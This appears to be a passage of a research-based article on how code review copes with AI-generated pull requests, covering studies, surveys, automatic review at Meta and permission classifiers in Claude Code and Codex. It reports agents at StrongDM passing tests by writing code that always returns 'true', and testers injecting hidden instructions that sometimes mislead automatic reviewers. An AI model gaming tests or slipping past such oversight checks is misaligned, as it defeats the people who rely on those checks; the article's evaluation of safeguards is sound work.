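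The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. An approval without comment can follow a careful reading, but the median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

The 90th-percentile completion time for merged pull requests peaked near 66 hours in 2025, then fell because more changes bypassed the slow review queue. For pull requests with a written human comment, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the growth.

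*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports similar pressure at Meta, where code changes per developer rose 51% in a year and the average change roughly doubled in length. These figures suggest that each developer produced about three times as many lines to review. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting for review.

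### What a flat revert rate shows

Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of the company's pull requests than before, and developers' own revert rates didn't rise when they started using AI. A sudden drop in quality would probably have affected these figures, so they are reasonable evidence against one.

They are much weaker evidence that reviewers missed nothing. A revert happens only when someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and chooses to undo that change instead of patching it. If the billing agent's fix charges by the day when the contract specifies full months, nobody will revert it until someone compares an invoice with the contract. With fewer human readers, people may also notice fewer faults. And a flat share can hide a growing number of reverts. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times, while all pull requests rose 1.8 times.

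Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, but without issue-tracker data the researchers couldn't tell whether developers were clearing old faults or repairing new ones. In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers opened a bug fix somewhat more often than after other changes, but they also opened new features more often, by nearly the same margin. They seem to have been busier in general, not tied up with repairs. However, this comparison counted only fixes by the same developer in the same repository, so it missed faults that a colleague repaired.

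Reverts could also have stayed flat because human review never caught many of the faults that lead to them, or because the AI reviewers caught those faults instead. The study can't separate these explanations, and it didn't measure incidents or how hard the code had become to maintain.

He et al. describe the company as close to an ideal case for AI because it encouraged experiments, set no limit on AI spending and had many new repositories. They therefore treat the increase in output as an upper bound, not a typical result. AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase could be due to chance.

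A company with mostly old code would probably get fewer extra pull requests and so have less to review, but its reviews wouldn't necessarily hold up better. The company in the study could afford automated review for most of its changes, and its spending on one coding tool alone rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month.

### Who pays for the review

The company's target counted merged pull requests, which rise when authors work faster, but not the time reviewers spent. The count can be a very poor guide to that time when one person asks for a change and another checks it.

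Suppose a programmer needs an hour to write a change by hand or five minutes to ask an agent for it, and a colleague needs 15 minutes to review either version.

| One hour of the author's time | Written by hand | Requested from an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1 | 12 |
| Reviewer's time | 15 minutes | 3 hours |
| Author's share of the human work | 80% | 25% |

The human time per change falls from 75 minutes to 20, so the company gains if it needs all 12 changes and the reviewer has three hours to spare. But all the time saved is the author's, and the reviewer now has 12 times as much work. If the author also stops reading the code before submitting it, the reviewer has to do that checking too.

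When the person who requests a change is also its only reviewer, as often happens with agents' pull requests on GitHub, both requesting and reviewing take that person's time, so they have a reason to stop making requests when they fall behind on reviews. But nobody independent checks the work.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports what 239 reviewers said about this imbalance. They appear to be the same people who told the researchers what evidence they wanted before approving AI-written code. Of the 239, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. One objected to work that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". The survey didn't time anyone, so the ten minutes and the hour are only illustrative.

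The researchers call the extra work "reviewability debt". It builds up when a pull request looks finished but leaves the reviewer to work out what it is for, whether anyone tested it properly and who will maintain it. Passing automated tests doesn't remove this extra work. If a change meant to tidy code without altering what it does passed the tests, 52.3% of reviewers would probably accept it without asking for more explanation when a person wrote it, compared with 19.7% when an AI did. Respondents always answered the questions about people's changes first, which may have exaggerated the difference.

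Less experienced contributors may also get less help from reviewers. When Rahman and colleagues asked reviewers to rank eight activities by the time they took, running the code moved up about one place for AI's changes, while writing feedback moved down 0.8. Rankings don't show whether total time rose, but they suggest that reviewers spend relatively more effort checking and less explaining. Some respondents said they had stopped writing long, educational comments on work that looked like unedited AI output. A newcomer who did learn something from writing the change could miss out on those comments if a reviewer mistook it for unedited AI output.

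### When the reviewers are volunteers

Open-source maintainers often review unsolicited work from strangers. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", meaning low-quality AI output, and found 1,786 in 76 projects by the end of July 2026. The monthly number rose from at most five before September 2025 to more than 300 from May 2026.

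Maintainers merged 11 of the pull requests. Of those that were closed, they closed 90% by hand, and half of the unmerged requests were closed within about six hours. Most of the 1,074 authors had submitted only one, so each request may have seemed a small imposition, but together they added up for the maintainers. Transformers, a library for running AI models, received 454 requests from 298 people.

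The study found at most 342 cases in a month across 10,000 projects, and two projects received about 42% of the total, so it doesn't show a heavy load across open source. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed projects that close such work without marking it.

The effort of making a request used to limit how many requests reviewers received. In a talk reported by LWN, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, said that before AI, people put real effort into finding a security problem to report. Now they can ask a model for one with almost no effort, but the maintainers still have to assess it.

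Better AI output can increase the review load. By May 2026, curl was receiving security reports at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. The reports were also much better than before. A maintainer can quickly dismiss an obviously worthless report, but a credible one needs investigation and perhaps a fix. The minutes per review in a company's estimate can therefore rise as its agents improve.

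## When proposals outnumber reviewers

The company with 12 coding agents receives 72 pull requests a day and can review 40. Four more reviewers would close the gap, but the agents' output can double again faster than the company can hire. The alternatives are to accept fewer proposals for review, make each one quicker to review, or let some take effect without a person reading them.

### Limiting open proposals

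The company could cap open pull requests at 40, so that an agent must wait for a reviewer to finish one before it opens another. Since the team completes 40 reviews a day, each pull request would then wait about a day, compared with 16 days once 640 have piled up. But agents would sit idle, and someone would have to decide which tasks matter most. Companies used to decide that before anyone wrote code, because programmers' time was expensive. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), the head of CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, says this no longer happens.

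Meta's agents work from sets of stored instructions for particular jobs, such as removing unused code. Meta gives each set a daily limit of 10 to 2,000 changes, according to Adams and colleagues. The highest limits go to sets with a good safety record, so one faulty set can't flood the queue.

Agents and authors can get around a limit by packing more into each pull request, so the company should watch the average size as well as the number.

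### Checking before a person reviews

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, asked reviewers what helps. They interviewed 24 developers at a large software company (three of the four authors work at Microsoft) and received 2,590 usable survey responses in July and August 2026. Among developers who could compare, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22% said easier.

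| Measure | Had used it or seen it used | Ranked it among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors check their own work before submitting | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
| The team documents unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| A pull request must be ready before anyone reviews it | 41% | 15% |
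| The system blocks very large pull requests | 18% | 11% |
| Meetings or messages about review norms | 22% | 3% |

Newman and colleagues conclude that support from the organisation and checks before submission help most. People could rank only measures they knew, so the last column understates the rarer ones. About six in ten of those who had seen size limits ranked them in their top two, compared with fewer than half for documentation. These are opinions from the 9% of invited developers who responded, and the study didn't test whether the measures saved time or caught errors.

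A colleague can reasonably spend less time reviewing a change if the programmer who requested it has already read it, run the tests and fixed any problems. The review may then take 8 minutes instead of 15, which is enough to stop the queue from growing. The total work may not fall, but part of it moves to the programmer, who saved time by using an agent.

One engineering manager asks authors to run the team's review agent before they submit. Because this check is easy to skip, he asks an AI the same question himself to see whether they did. Another warning sign is an author who can't explain a change. Of the developers surveyed, 49% said this had become more common and 26% said it had become less common.

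### Sorting by risk

Meta goes further and lets some changes through without human review. Its system, RADAR, first looks at where a change came from. A mechanical rewrite that always works the same way needs approval only once, for the method. If an AI model wrote the change, it has to pass three checks:

1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive changes, such as those to code covered by financial reporting law.
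2. A trained model predicts how likely the change is to cause an incident. Depending on the source, only the safest 20% or 50% of changes go on.
3. A language model reads the code. It must recognise every part as a safe kind of change, such as a new test, and be at least 8 out of 10 confident.

A change that fails any check goes to a person. For agents that work from stored instructions, a single incident in the past 60 days also disqualifies the instructions. After approval, an agent's change waits for a set time before it merges, and a person can reject it during that time, which is level 6 on the 1978 scale. The rules for changes submitted by people are stricter, and some of those changes merge immediately but a person reviews them afterwards.

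RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it merged were reverted a third as often as others and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR selects changes that look safe, so they should cause fewer incidents even if its review adds nothing. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the 10% of changes that the model scores as riskiest include 60% of those that cause incidents. In that example, a change in the riskiest 10% is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as one in the rest, before any review.

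A fairer test would randomly assign similar low-risk changes to human or automatic review, but the paper doesn't report one. It also doesn't give incident rates before and after Meta raised one risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, so the effect of that decision on incidents is unknown. The paper reports a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a change, but a time can't fall by more than 100%.

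Changes that a sorter labels safe don't get a second look. The billing agent's fix changes one line and passes its tests, so it might well be rated low risk, even though it alters every customer's bill. The company therefore needs a rule that a person reviews any change affecting charges, whatever its risk score.

### Reviewing a sample

Reviewing a random sample of the pull requests labeled low-risk can show whether the label is reliable. Suppose the sorter puts 42 of the 72 daily pull requests in the low-risk group. The team reviews the other 30 and a random 8 of the 42, or 38 in total, which is just within its capacity.

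After 20 days, reviewers have read 160 low-risk changes. If they found no faults and would have caught any that were there, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 2% of the group are faulty. If they catch only 55% of faults, the limit rises to about 3.4%, so up to 23 of the 680 changes that nobody read could be faulty.

Sampling therefore measures the risk but prevents few individual mistakes, so it suits changes that the company can still reverse after finding a fault. The sample has to be random to represent the changes nobody reviews. In Newman's survey, 40% of developers said they choose which pull requests to review by importance or by where they can add most. That is a sensible use of their time, but it gives little information about the changes they skip. If customers keep reporting faults in unreviewed changes while reviewers find few in the sample, either the sample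 isn't random or the reviewers are missing things.

### AI reviewers

AI can read every pull request, and most developers in Newman's survey thought it helped. Of those who answered, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse, while 68% said it had made them faster and 11% slower.

Yet respondents who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, probably because people with long queues are more likely to turn to AI. The survey can't show how much difficulty they would have had without it. But AI comments also give people more to read and check. More than half of respondents said that the comments missed important issues at least half the time, and a similar share said the comments were too long or complicated.

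A second model doesn't automatically catch what the first one missed. Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, tested several arrangements on 105 programming problems, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout:

| Arrangement | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One agent, no review | 77% |
| The agent reviews its own code | 77% |
| A separate reviewer | 77% |
| Two separate reviewers | 75% |
| A reviewer, and a critic who challenges the review | 87% |

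The critic was less useful in reviews of 100 real pull requests. Qiu and Gill scored each arrangement by how well its comments matched those of the human reviewers, with 1 being a perfect match. A single reviewer scored 0.495, and a reviewer with a critic scored 0.457. In one case, the critic found a real bug but gave in when the reviewer confidently dismissed it without citing any code. When the researchers required evidence from the code to settle disagreements, the score rose to 0.533. They had designed that rule after studying failures on the same pull requests, so the gain may be smaller on others.

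Many companies use a weaker arrangement. In a CodeRabbit-sponsored survey of 377 engineers and managers, reported by Kerner, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote, and 14% said they had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code.

AI reviewers can also keep adding comments. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. According to Wang's *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026), the team aims for the least human review time "that doesn't raise reverts or incidents". That limit is clear, but reverts and incidents don't reflect faults that nobody has noticed yet. A team can test an AI reviewer with planted errors, just as it tests human reviewers.

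### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

AI can also take over permission prompts. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic sorts actions into three groups:

- Actions that only read, or that fit a narrow rule the user has written, run immediately. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program.
- Edits to files inside the project also run, because the user can review and reverse them with version control.
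- Everything else goes to a classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the case. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and both stages together blocked 0.4%. At that rate, the billing agent's session of 120 actions would have about a 38% chance of at least one mistaken block. The second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed, from 6.6% to 17% on the 52 real cases of overreach.

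The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence its decision, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach it. But the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

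Only the user's own words count as permission. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise deleting branches on a shared server, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way rather than get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if nobody is there to ask. With manual approval, the user faces the same kind of prompt at which Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, though the repeated blocks may make the user more alert.

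### What the field results show

Anthropic studied auto mode in real use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, and how clearly the user had asked for it. A rating of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval.

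These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety system flagged 100 with manual approval and 300 in auto mode. The percentages would mean about 6 harmful sessions with manual approval and 7 in auto mode. With equal numbers flagged, manual approval would have had more than twice as many harmful sessions as auto mode. Anthropic's article doesn't include the flagging rate for each mode, so the difference across all sessions could be larger, smaller or reversed.

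Users also chose their own mode, and those who approve actions by hand may be doing riskier work. On the other hand, auto mode sessions may run longer and so have more chances to go wrong. The comparison is evidence that auto mode wasn't obviously worse, but it doesn't show that switching to auto mode cuts harm by more than half.

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert made-up attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic studied the attacks that the classifier missed and strengthened it, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Both figures combine attacks that Anthropic had seen with others it hadn't. On the unseen attacks, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught, which suggests the improvement carries over to new attacks. The 7% isn't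 an estimate for ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review. Codex normally works in a *sandbox*, an enclosed environment where it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands. It must ask before doing anything outside the sandbox, and Auto-review sends those requests to a second agent instead of the user.

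*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 needed review. The automatic reviewer approved 713 and rejected 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three. A user approving by hand would have been interrupted 720 times instead of 3.

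The 99% approval rate doesn't show how well this reviewer catches bad actions, just as the 97% rate doesn't show how well Claude Code's users do. In tests with known bad actions, the reviewer rejected 90.3% of made-up cases in which an agent went too far, and 99.3% of attacks that used hidden instructions to steal secrets, upload data or run an attacker's code. The second figure falls to 90.2% when attacks that used hidden instructions to delete or tamper with data are included, though the researchers considered most of the additional misses less serious.

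The reviewer sees more than Anthropic's classifier does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and tool results, and can look up missing facts. It could therefore check where a job number came from, but it also reads text that an attacker may have written. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands.

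Codex interrupts the agent's work after three consecutive rejections, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can allow one retry of a rejected action, but the reviewer checks it again. If users see too many routine requests, OpenAI advises them to widen the sandbox slightly, for instance by adding one folder, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve such requests. These measures don't help with harm inside the sandbox, because the reviewer checks only requests to leave it.

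Trajectory Labs compared the two products for Anthropic, using 72 scenarios with hidden instructions and ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. With all protections off, the rates were 0.09% and 19.03%, respectively. Auto-review therefore cut successful attacks by more than two thirds. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without protections, so the test provides little evidence about how much auto mode adds. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

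### Moving people to plans and tests

If AI handles small faults, people can spend their time deciding whether a change should be made. In Newman's survey, 71% of developers said their reviews had shifted towards design and intent, and 14% disagreed. More than half said they spend more effort checking that a change solves the right problem. Some of that effort is unwelcome. Interviewees described pull requests whose purpose even the author couldn't explain.

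Reviewers also learn less when they read less code. Sixty-two percent said review now feels less like a chance to mentor the author, and 19% disagreed. Opinion was evenly split on whether review had become less useful for keeping up with the code. One interviewee was reluctant to automate his reviews because they were his main way of knowing what was happening in the product.

If tests replace reading the code, the agent must not control the tests. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes how agents at StrongDM, a security software company, passed narrow tests by writing code that always returned "true". The team switched to *scenarios*, descriptions of what a user should be able to do, and often keeps them outside the code so that agents can't change them. It also built copies of services such as Slack and Google Docs, on which it can run thousands of scenarios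 an hour.

In the billing case, the account manager could work out 20 invoices by hand from the contract and store them where the agent can't edit them. Unlike the agent's own test, these invoices would expose a misreading of the contract. The method fails in situations that no scenario covers, such as when a customer adds users and cancels on the same day.

### Dropping human review

StrongDM's rules bar people from writing or reviewing code. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes an OpenAI team that tried something close to this, with Codex writing all the code for its product. In five months, the team grew from three engineers to seven and merged about 1,500 pull requests. People may review them but don't have to, and agents review one another's work. Few checks can block a merge, because at this speed "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive".

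In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues for the same direction in general, on the grounds that reviewers were never good at finding deep faults, that they tend to approve AI-written code because it looks right, and that their queue grows with every improvement in the agents. Monperrus concludes that compulsory human review adds delay without real assurance. The evidence on approval habits supports part of this argument, but weak human review doesn't show that AI review is strong. The paper offers no new experiment, and it acknowledges that a reviewing model may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code and that an attacker can hide instructions in a pull request. To address these risks, it proposes using several independent reviewers and keeping human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code.

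In August 2026, the developers of Debian, a free operating system built by volunteers, voted on eight proposals and chose one that neither endorses nor bans AI tools. Under Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), contributors should understand, review and test AI output before submitting it, and they are answerable for it. They should also discuss bulk changes in advance. They are encouraged, but not required, to say when they used AI. Developers preferred this proposal to an outright ban by 287 votes to 115.

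The strongest arguments for human work came from proposals that lost. One was that AI-written submissions save the sender's time by taking up volunteer reviewers' time. Another was that newcomers who rely on AI never learn enough to replace the volunteers who leave. The winning text doesn't require a second person to review each change. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* points out that the text adds no new check and relies on the step that tends to shrink as volume grows.

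The two sides also build different things. OpenAI's product had hundreds of internal users and some outside testers, so the team could correct a bad change quickly. Debian's reputation depends on stability, and a fault in a release reaches computers that the project doesn't control. Neither side reports how many faults its approach catches. McCarthy and Lopopolo describe speed and output, and Debian has no measure of how carefully contributors read what they submit.

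Dropping review also changes who answers for the result. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that StrongDM's rules upset the usual way of assigning responsibility for software, and that existing regulation isn't ready for this. Debian holds whoever submits a change responsible for it. A company could adopt the same rule without human review, but submitters would then be responsible for code they had never read.

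It is also unclear how well such code holds up. Lopopolo's team used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code, because Codex copied bad patterns it found in the project. The team then wrote down its standards as rules and had agents look for violations and propose fixes. People can review most of these fixes in under a minute. Lopopolo says the team still doesn't know whether a system written entirely by agents will stay coherent over several years.
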